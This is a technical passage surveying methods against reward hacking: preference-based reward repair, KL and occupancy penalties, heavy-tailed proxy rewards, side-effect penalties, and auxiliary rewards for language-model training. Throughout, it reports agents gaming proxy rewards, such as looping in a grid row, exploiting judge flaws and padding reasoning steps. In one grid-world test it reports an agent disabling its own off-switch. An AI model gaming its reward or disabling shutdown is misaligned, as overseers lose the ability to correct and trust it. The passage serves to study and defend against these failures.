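The paper proves two theorems that bound the total reward PBRR loses while it learns, but they apply to a variant with an additional exploration rule. The tested version always compares the current policy with the reference policy. For this version, a separate theorem guarantees only that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward.

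This theorem assumes that the judge decides by regret, which is how much return a run's choices lose compared with the best choice in each state. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and compares every possible run of the two policies, and that the repaired reward fits all the judgements.

1. The policy is the best one for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and no reference run can have less.
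2. The repaired reward agrees with every judgement, so under the true reward, too, no reference run has less regret than any of the policy's runs.
3. A policy's average regret is the gap between its return and the best possible return, so the policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

The experiments did not meet these assumptions, because the simulated judge made random errors, judged by return and saw only a sample of runs. The guarantee is also weak when the reference policy is poor. If that policy is random, the guarantee is only that the repaired reward leads to behaviour no worse than random, although the measured results were much better.

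### Treating the written reward as evidence

PBRR asks for judgements to find out where the proxy is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead ask what the designer probably meant by the proxy, given the situations they had in mind when they wrote it. They assume that the chance of a designer writing a particular reward is proportional to

e^(βV),

where V is the average true return of the behaviour that this reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, then turns the written reward into a probability for each possible true reward.

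In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward function assigns no meaningful value to lava, and any value would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. The agent therefore treats the value of lava as unknown.

Knowing that a reward is uncertain helps only if the agent plans cautiously. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 2 in reward, and crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. An agent that maximises average reward takes the shortcut, which is better by 2 on average, while an agent that plans for the worst case goes around because the shortcut could be worse by 8.

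Agents that planned in this way reliably avoided lava in the simplest simulated maps. They did less well when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as one of the familiar terrains. The method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, but the classifier's labels are not weighted sums of those readings. The agent therefore had to both find weights that fitted the designer's intended behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights were. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggest asking the designer further questions. They leave tests with human designers to later work.

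This method suits rewards that were adequate where the designer tested them, so it does not suit the six-cell row, where the agent loops in the same environment the designer wrote the reward for. The calculation would count looping as approximately what the designer wanted, and give more weight to true rewards under which looping is good.

### Correcting single actions

A person who sees an agent make a mistake may find it easier to name a better action than to compare two long runs. In the method of Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, a labeller watches a short segment, picks one state and says what the agent should have done there. Training then reduces

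max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*),

where a* is the labeller's action, max picks the largest value over all actions a, and m(a) is 0 for a* and 0.05 for every other action. If the agent values "left" at 0.50 and "right" at 0.48, and the labeller chooses "right", the loss is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.48 = 0.07. It reaches zero when "right" leads by 0.05.

This changes the agent's estimated values but not the proxy reward. If the agent then trained on the proxy alone, it could return to its earlier behavior, so the method keeps applying the labels while the agent learns from the reward. In the six-cell row, two "right" labels, in cells 2 and 3, would be enough. But a label directly covers only one state, and the method produces no repaired reward that a designer could inspect or use to train another agent.

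Jiang and colleagues labelled at most 1 per cent of the agent's moves. In the Atari game Boxing, their agent scored 62 with 2,000 labels from a simulated labeller that averaged 66. An agent that only copied the labels scored 21, and one that learned only from the proxy scored 2. The method also performed well when fewer than a quarter of the labels were random.

A small study used 500 human labels for each of two tasks, the game Pong and motorway driving. In the driving task, the proxy only penalised crashes, while the labellers' instructions set the goal of driving as fast as possible without crashing. The resulting agent drove almost at the maximum speed and overtook other cars, which the researchers could not achieve with the proxy alone. It crashed in 22 per cent of test episodes, compared with 41 per cent for an agent that only copied the labels. The researchers have no theory yet of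 when two imperfect signals will correct each other and when they will share a fault.

### Human judges, long runs and untried behaviour

The PBRR experiments used simulated judges because expert human judgements would have cost too much. At one minute per comparison, a single round of the pandemic task would take 104 hours. Human judges may also make more errors than simulated ones, or different ones. In the tomato task, PBRR did worse when the simulated judge got a pair right 75 per cent of the time instead of 90. When Cao and colleagues flipped 15 per cent of judgements at random, including easy ones, success on the button task fell below 50 per cent with every prior.

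Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers make 400 comparisons for a window-opening task. The agent with a prior learned faster than PEBBLE, though the test covered only one task, with five training runs per method. The volunteers could see each segment's total true reward, but in some comparisons most of them preferred the segment with the lower total. A movement that scores well can look clumsy. These choices were mistakes only if the benchmark's reward, rather than the volunteers' taste, defines the task.

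Choosing how much of a run to show the judge is also difficult. In the six-cell row without the reward at cell 2, a segment that goes from cell 2 to cell 4 and one that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 both earn nothing. A simulated judge that adds up the rewards would rate them equally, but a person would prefer the one that gets closer to the goal. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, earlier research by Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's choices between segments better than total reward does. Regret could not be calculated in the paper's larger tasks, so its experiments mostly compared complete runs, for which total reward is a more realistic basis for judgement.

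Judging a complete run makes it harder to tell which step was at fault. In the traffic task, each judgement covers 300 steps, and the researchers suspect that this caused much of the noise in their results. They had to cut the 5,760-step glucose runs into thirds to fit them into memory. The experiments with residual reward models avoid this problem by using 50-step segments, but their simulated judge chose by adding up rewards, so its choices may differ from a person's.

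Even a perfect judge cannot correct an error that no comparison reveals. Suppose an agent must choose one of four doors, and the reference policy always opens door C.

| Door | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 |

The agent first opens A. The judge prefers C to A, so PBRR lowers the reward for A, and the agent opens D in the next round. The judge prefers D to C, which matches the proxy's ranking, so PBRR has nothing to correct. The agent never tries B, the best door, because the proxy gives it too low a reward. PBRR finds rewards that are too high much more easily than rewards that are too low, because the agent seeks out only high rewards.

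The variant with additional exploration could eventually open door B, because it can compare the pair of policies that the judgements so far leave most in doubt. This requires working out which policies could still be the best, and the researchers consider that intractable in their four main tasks. They tested the variant only in random environments with six states and three actions, where a program could list all 729 deterministic policies.

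## Penalising distance from trusted behaviour

Preference-Based Reward Repair uses a reference policy to find errors in the proxy reward. A designer can instead leave the proxy unchanged and penalise the agent for departing from the reference policy, which doesn't require collecting any judgements. This approach assumes that the proxy is most reliable for familiar behaviour. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind its reward, where high scores no longer indicate quality.

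### Penalising unusual actions

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent chooses action a with probability P(a) and the reference policy chooses it with probability Q(a), the divergence in that state is the sum over all actions of

P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

Suppose the reference chooses action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent. An agent that chooses each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. An agent that always chooses B has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. If the reference never chooses an action, any agent that might choose it has an infinite divergence.

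The agent maximises the proxy reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its policy from a trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy chooses action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, and B earns 1 more than A on the proxy. The best policy under the penalty then chooses B 23 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 86 per cent at β = 0.25. The penalty limits the use of B equally whether B is a loophole or a real improvement. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems that train language models on human feedback use a KL penalty.

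In the six-cell row, suppose the reference policy goes right 90 per cent of the time in every cell. The agent still receives the faulty reward for entering cell 2, and incurs the penalty at every step. The table shows how much its best policy earns under the intended reward, compared with 2.187 for the direct walk.

| β | Intended return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
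| Large enough to make the agent copy the reference | 1.72 |

At β = 0.2, the agent turns back from cell 3 on 96 per cent of its visits and does far worse than the reference. At β = 1, it still turns back more often than the reference (17 per cent of visits compared with 10 per cent), so the penalty has not removed the fault. However, it almost never steps into cell 0, and it gains more from this than it loses by looping.

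### Similar actions, different states

A small change in an agent's actions can greatly change which states it visits. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and can slip into a bad state, from which it cannot return. At each step in the good state, the reference policy slips with probability 1 per cent and the agent with 2 per cent. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004, but with γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time spent in the bad state rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

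*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the same effect in the blood glucose task. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the agent gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy does. Its actions look similar to the reference policy's, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s. If ν is the reference policy's occupancy measure, the chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum over all states and actions of

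(μ − ν)²/ν.

In the slipping example, the chi-squared divergence is 0.010 between the action choices in the good state, but 0.11 between the shares of time spent in the two states. With γ = 0.999 and slip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the first figure falls to 0.001 and the second stays at 0.11. Laidlaw and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action choices can guarantee an improvement. For every standard measure of divergence, however the designer scales it, there is a task in which some policy raises the penalised score but earns less true reward than the reference.

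They prefer chi-squared to KL because it penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily. Suppose the agent spends half its time on something the reference policy does in one step out of a thousand. The KL divergence is 2.8, and the square root of chi-squared, which their method uses, is 15.8. If the reference policy does it in one step out of a million, KL rises only to 6.2, while the square root of chi-squared rises to 500.

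### Correlated proxies and the bound

The analysis first defines a reasonable proxy. It standardises the true reward and the proxy by subtracting each one's average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation under that policy, which gives t for the true reward and p for the proxy. The proxy is r-correlated if the average of t × p over the states and actions that the reference visits equals r, and r is positive. The two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions that the reference never visits.

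Now let T and P be the averages of t and p under a new policy. Both are zero for the reference, so they measure how far the new policy improves on it. The theorem guarantees that

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The proof has three steps.

1. Under the reference policy, the quantity p − rt has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, replacing the reference's occupancy measure with the new policy's can raise this average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
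3. The new average is P − rT, so P − rT is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

If r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25, the square-root term is 0.4. A policy with P = 0.45 then improves the true reward by at least 0.083 standard deviations. With P = 0.3, the lower bound is −0.167, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

The agent therefore maximises its average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty. The designer has to estimate r, because calculating it would require the true reward. Even when a better policy exists, there may be no policy that raises the bound above zero, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a task for every r between 0 and 1.

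### Results in five environments

Occupancy measures are too hard to calculate exactly in large tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

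They tested it on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. In a fifth task, training a language model, they compared penalties on actions, using a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
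|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the reference policy in every task. A KL penalty on actions prevented this, but it brought almost no gain in the pandemic task and left the agent slightly below the reference policy in the glucose task. The occupancy penalty made a large difference in the glucose task.

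For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, comparing actions and comparing occupancy are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred responses from the models with the chi-squared penalty over those from the starting model 52 to 54 per cent of the time. With the KL penalty, the range was 12 to 54 per cent because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

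The figures in the table are for the best penalty weight in each case, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. The weight strongly affects the results. In the traffic task, using a quarter of the best weight for the occupancy penalty gave a median of −54 instead of −1.15.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) later reported in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that ORPO agents still visited states and actions that the reference never visits, where the theorem gives no protection. The implementation's discriminator had received too little training to recognise them, and more training greatly reduced these visits. The researchers detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, though they suspect that the discriminator may have missed some.

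Liu and colleagues also train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the notation above, that worst case is

T = rP − √((1 − r²)(χ² − P²)).

For r = 0.6, χ² = 0.25 and P = 0.45, this guarantees an improvement of 0.096 instead of 0.083. Their agents had better worst-case returns than ORPO agents and earned comparable true rewards. The first result is partly by design, because their method maximises worst-case return. They also chose r by worst-case return, which a designer can calculate without knowing the true reward.

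### What a weak reference costs

A penalty for leaving the reference policy also discourages improvements on it. In the six-cell row, a reference that moves left or right at random has an intended return of −0.37. With β = 1, the penalised agent improves this to 0.85, well below the 2.00 it reaches with the better reference.

The pandemic task shows the same limit. Training on the true reward improved the reference policy's score by 9.6 points, while the best penalty, a KL penalty on the states visited, improved it by only 2.0. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement. The reference policy may not be the only cause, because the pandemic proxy also omits the political cost of lockdowns.

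Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is close to the best possible policy, any policy with a positive bound is at least as close. If the reference is poor, the bound guarantees only that the agent will be no worse than the reference. Preference-Based Reward Repair beat penalties of this kind on most of the same tasks, but it needs new judgements.

### Rare but enormous errors

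A KL penalty can also fail when the proxy occasionally gives an enormous reward by mistake. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist that combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

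To see why, suppose a new policy earns a reward above t with probability 10/t, which adds at least 10 to its average reward. The table compares a heavy-tailed reference policy, whose reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², with a light-tailed one, whose reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

| t | New policy's chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
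| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 100 |

With a heavy tail, the agent can make the mistake rarer and larger until the KL penalty almost disappears. It then behaves like the reference nearly all the time, so the true reward barely changes while the proxy reward looks excellent. With a light tail, the same gain always incurs a penalty of about 10. Kwa and colleagues note that comparing states instead of actions would not help, because the weakness is in KL itself.

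They also prove that if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they expect real reward models to violate it.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models for language. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random text. They then searched for text that one of the models scored unusually highly. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. These models therefore did not allow the low-divergence exploit that the theorem describes. Capping the reward is still a simple precaution, because a light-tailed score does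 not prove that the error is light-tailed.

Replacing KL with another divergence can also help. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the average proxy reward. In the table, the order-2 divergence stays at 4.6 as t grows.

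The two penalties also lead to different policies. With KL, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by an exponential function of the response's reward. With the order-2 divergence, the best policy drops every response whose reward is below a threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining response by how far its reward exceeds the threshold, so an extreme reward has much less influence than with KL.

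Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a language model on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They raised the size of each proxy score to a power of up to 10, which preserved the ranking of responses but stretched the extremes. With a KL penalty, higher proxy scores did not consistently come with higher scores from a stronger reward model. The two scores rose together more reliably with higher-order Rényi penalties. The theorem limits how far the proxy can rise but does not guarantee that the true reward rises with it.

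### Penalising changes to the world

A different penalty compares the state of the world with a baseline state that the agent has not disturbed. In the grid example, the designer had to decide that breaking the vase was as bad as 20 extra steps. This side-effect penalty is meant to discourage such damage without the designer having to list everything the agent might break.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β × d from the reward at each step, where d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state. The designer has to choose both the measure and the baseline.

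One simple penalty measures how hard it would be to return from the current state s to the baseline state b. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as γ raised to the number of steps in the shortest route, or zero if there is no route. The penalty is 1 − R(s, b). It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

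Relative reachability counts how many options the agent has lost. It is the average over all states x of

max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, and the time needed to reach a state does not matter (γ = 1). The agent can reach all four combinations from the baseline, where both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two combinations reachable, so the penalty is 0.5, and it rises to 0.75 if the agent breaks both, because only one combination is then reachable.

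Attainable utility preservation, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return on auxiliary reward i after action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

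Suppose doing nothing leaves two auxiliary returns at 10 and 5, and breaking a vase lowers the second to 2. The penalty is λ × 3/15. The method needs no information about vases, as long as some auxiliary return depends on them.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The full version in the table compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and each of the next three rows changes one feature.

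| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full attainable utility preservation | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalised only for losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
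| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same things. The relative reachability agent was compared with a baseline in which it had never acted, and it was penalised only for losses, so its two failures match those in the two rows above it. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass every test with a better choice of baseline and penalty.

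### How the baseline creates new faults

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

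A baseline in which the agent has never acted solves this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own useful work. In another test, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt, where it would otherwise break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent receives a penalty at every step that the vase remains intact. The agent therefore collects the 50 and then puts the vase back on the belt.

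This happened with most of the measures tested, although an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. One exception was relative reachability that ignored travel time and penalised only losses. Under this measure, removing the vase closed off no options, so the agent had no penalty to avoid.

The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in only the last step. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and putting the vase back does not cancel that penalty. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility with this baseline scored close to the maximum in the sushi, vase and box environments.

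The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate several more steps of doing nothing, both from the state after the action and from the state after inaction, and compare the results. This requires a model of the environment. An agent without such a model failed the off-switch test. With γ = 0.996, it was penalised for a difference of 1 in an auxiliary return when it disabled the switch, whereas a comparison with actually being off would have given a difference of 250.

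The off-switch also shows why the full version penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables the switch keeps options it would otherwise lose, so a penalty for losses alone does not discourage this. But penalising gains can also discourage useful changes. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues found that they disabled it, so details of the implementation evidently matter.

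Doing nothing can be harmful. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The baseline then already includes the damage from a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline of following the road, but a designer would have to define such a default for each task.

λ, the penalty weight, must also be chosen carefully. In the grid worlds, ending the episode removes all the auxiliary returns and so incurs the full penalty of λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

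Side-effect penalties help when a reward leaves something out, such as the value of a vase. They do not help when the reward encourages harmless but useless behaviour. In the six-cell row, shuttling between cells leaves every cell reachable, so relative reachability with γ = 1 would not penalise it. Attainable utility preservation would impose the full penalty of λ for reaching cell 5, because that ends the episode. This would strengthen the agent's incentive to keep looping.

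## Adding auxiliary terms when training language models

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a language model as a reinforcement learning agent in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the longer text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The model usually receives one reward, when the answer is finished, and nearly all training programs set γ = 1. A lower value would favour short answers. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer would be worth about 0.61 after 500 tokens and 0.22 after 1,500.

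The main reward is a proxy that comes either from a learned judge (a second model that scores answers) or from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Text has no spatial distance to measure, so designers instead measure how much an answer differs from other answers, how close it is to a reference answer, or how far a partial answer has progressed towards a solution. They can combine any of these with a KL penalty, which measures the model's distance from an earlier version of itself.

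Several of the systems below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward r becomes

(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

In the basic method, every token in the answer receives this number as its credit. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. An auxiliary term can supply a signal in such cases, but the model then learns only from that term.

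### A bonus for unusual answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, wanted a model to try more varied solutions to mathematics problems. Their method, DIVER, adds a reward for differing from the other answers in the group. They measured the difference in two ways:

- Textual diversity is the average of 1 − BLEU between an answer and each of the others. BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share.
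- Equational diversity is the fraction of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the other answers. An answer with ten formulas, four of them unique, scores 0.4.

They treated diversity d as a potential, so the reward for each new token is γd(text with the token) − d(text without it). Over an answer of T tokens, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted rewards sum to γᵀd(answer) − d(prompt). The prompt's diversity is zero by definition, so the program only has to measure the finished answer. It adds λγᵀd(answer) to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

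The bonus can change which policy is best, although Hu and colleagues cite the invariance theorem as proof that it cannot. Grześ showed that the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, but here the final potential is the entire bonus. Suppose λ = 0.1 and γ = 1. A method that solves 30 per cent of problems with no diversity earns an average reward of 0.30, while one that solves only 22 per cent with a diversity of 0.9 earns 0.22 + 0.09 = 0.31.

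Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but the shaping term would then have no effect in algorithms that give each complete answer a single score. Every answer to a prompt would receive the same total shaping reward, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average reward.

Although Hu and colleagues believed the theorem applied, they expected reward hacking during training. Correct answers are rare on hard problems and diversity is easy to produce, so the model might learn to produce diverse answers rather than correct ones. As their two main safeguards, they capped the diversity score at 0.65 and gave the bonus only for correct answers. They also lowered λ from its initial value of 0.1 as training proceeded.

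The safeguards provide much of the protection that the theorem was supposed to provide. A wrong answer now receives no reward, and a correct one receives at most 1.065. A varied method must therefore solve more than 28 per cent of problems to outscore one that solves 30 per cent.

An ablation varied which answers received the bonus. When all answers or only wrong ones received it, test accuracy fell sharply and answers became extremely long, because longer answers scored higher on diversity. A length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. The ablation did not test the cap separately.

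GRPO's rescaling probably contributed to the failure. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, and half have a diversity score of 0.4 and half 0.6, giving rewards of 0.04 and 0.06. Rescaling turns these into −1 and +1, the same values that wrong and correct answers receive in a group where half the answers are correct. A small λ therefore does not limit the effect of the diversity term on problems that the model cannot solve.

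With the safeguards, DIVER improved on a variant of GRPO that loosens a limit on each training update to encourage exploration. Starting from a model with 7 billion parameters, a version using both diversity measures averaged 43.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for the GRPO variant, and 58.8 per cent on three tests from other fields, compared with 55.2. Training took about 5 per cent longer. But the GRPO variant's answers were more diverse than DIVER's on both measures (0.81 against 0.70 for text, and 0.58 against 0.48 for formulas), so greater overall diversity cannot explain the gain. Rewarding diversity only in correct answers may have encouraged more useful kinds of diversity.

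### Closeness to a reference answer

When no program can check a model's answer, the designer may still have a good written answer to use as a reference. The model writes its reasoning, and its reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several such rewards and finds that only the logarithm of the probability works well in every setting tested. The model learned nothing from rewards based on the plain probability when the answers were long.

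If a model gives each of the 200 tokens in an answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Raising each token's probability to 0.55 makes the answer about 190 million times more likely, but a reward equal to the answer's probability is still practically zero. The natural logarithm of that probability rises from −139 to −120, which is a usable signal.

### Rewarding progress towards a solution

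A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer is checked, so researchers have looked for ways to reward the intermediate steps. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into segments and estimates a potential after each one. At each of these points, it makes the model stop reasoning and answer immediately, several times, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential.

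An earlier method, MRT, used the same estimate differently. For each segment, it added a bonus proportional to the final result (1 or 0) minus the potential at that point. Ai and colleagues noticed that this rewards a model for getting into difficulty and then recovering. The table compares two correct solutions, each with two segments, and leaves out the weight on the bonus.

| Solution | Potential at the start, middle and end | Total MRT bonus | Total change in potential |
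|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| With a detour | 0.5, 0.1, 1 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 |

Under MRT the detour doubles the bonus. If the model receives the change in potential instead, the detour gains nothing and the segment that caused it is penalised. As before, the final potential is not always zero. It is close to 1 for a correct answer and close to 0 for a wrong one, so the cancellation leaves extra reward for being correct.

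Ai and colleagues then deliberately gave up strict invariance because the original reward does not penalize length. They multiply the new potential by a factor that falls from 1 for very short segments to 0.9 for long ones. A long segment that raises the potential from 0.80 to 0.85 receives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.80 = −0.035, whereas one that raises it from 0 to 0.05 receives 0.045. Long segments that make small gains are therefore rewarded when the model is stuck but penalized when it has nearly finished.

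Because the term has a weight of 0.3 and the potential stays between 0 and 1, a segment of a correct answer scores at least 0.7 and a segment of a wrong answer scores at most 0.3. On five mathematics benchmarks, the three models tested were 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than with GRPO, and their answers used 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens.

*ProcessThinker* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about videos, scoring each step by how often the model can reach the correct answer from there. The step reward alone gave an average accuracy of 59.7 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent when the researchers added a reward for the final answer. The step reward already depends on the correct answer, so the final-answer reward added little information. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to write the progress measure,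 which then serves as a potential.

Step scores from a learned judge are riskier because they need not depend on the outcome. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such judges can reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and adding their scores directly to the reward encourages more of it. The paper's remedy is to subtract from each answer's score the average for answers with the same outcome. If wrong answers average 0.8, one that scores 0.9 gains 0.1 instead of 0.9, and wrong answers as a group gain nothing.

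Models can also collect step rewards by adding steps that are correct but irrelevant, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). If every step scores 0.9 and the program adds the scores, ten steps earn twice as much as five. Yang and colleagues describe a fix that uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum, so that extra good steps do not increase the reward.

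### Limiting the judge's score

When the main reward is itself a judge's score, the designer can change its scale instead of adding a term. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the judge's score r for the model's answer with its score r_ref for a reference answer, written by the model as it was before this training. The reward is

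1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the reward is the judge's implied probability of preferring the new answer. The reward is 0.5 for a lead of 0, 0.953 for a lead of 3 and 0.99995 for a lead of 10, so raising the lead from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.05.

PAR never reverses the judge's ranking of two answers to the same prompt, but it can change which policy is best on average. Suppose one policy exploits a flaw in the judge to lead by 10 in a tenth of its answers, and trails by 0.5 in the rest. Its average raw lead is 0.55, which is better than a second policy's steady lead of 0.3. Under PAR, the first policy averages 0.44 and the second 0.57. The limit makes rare, enormous scores count for much less, and those are the scores the judge is most likely to get wrong.

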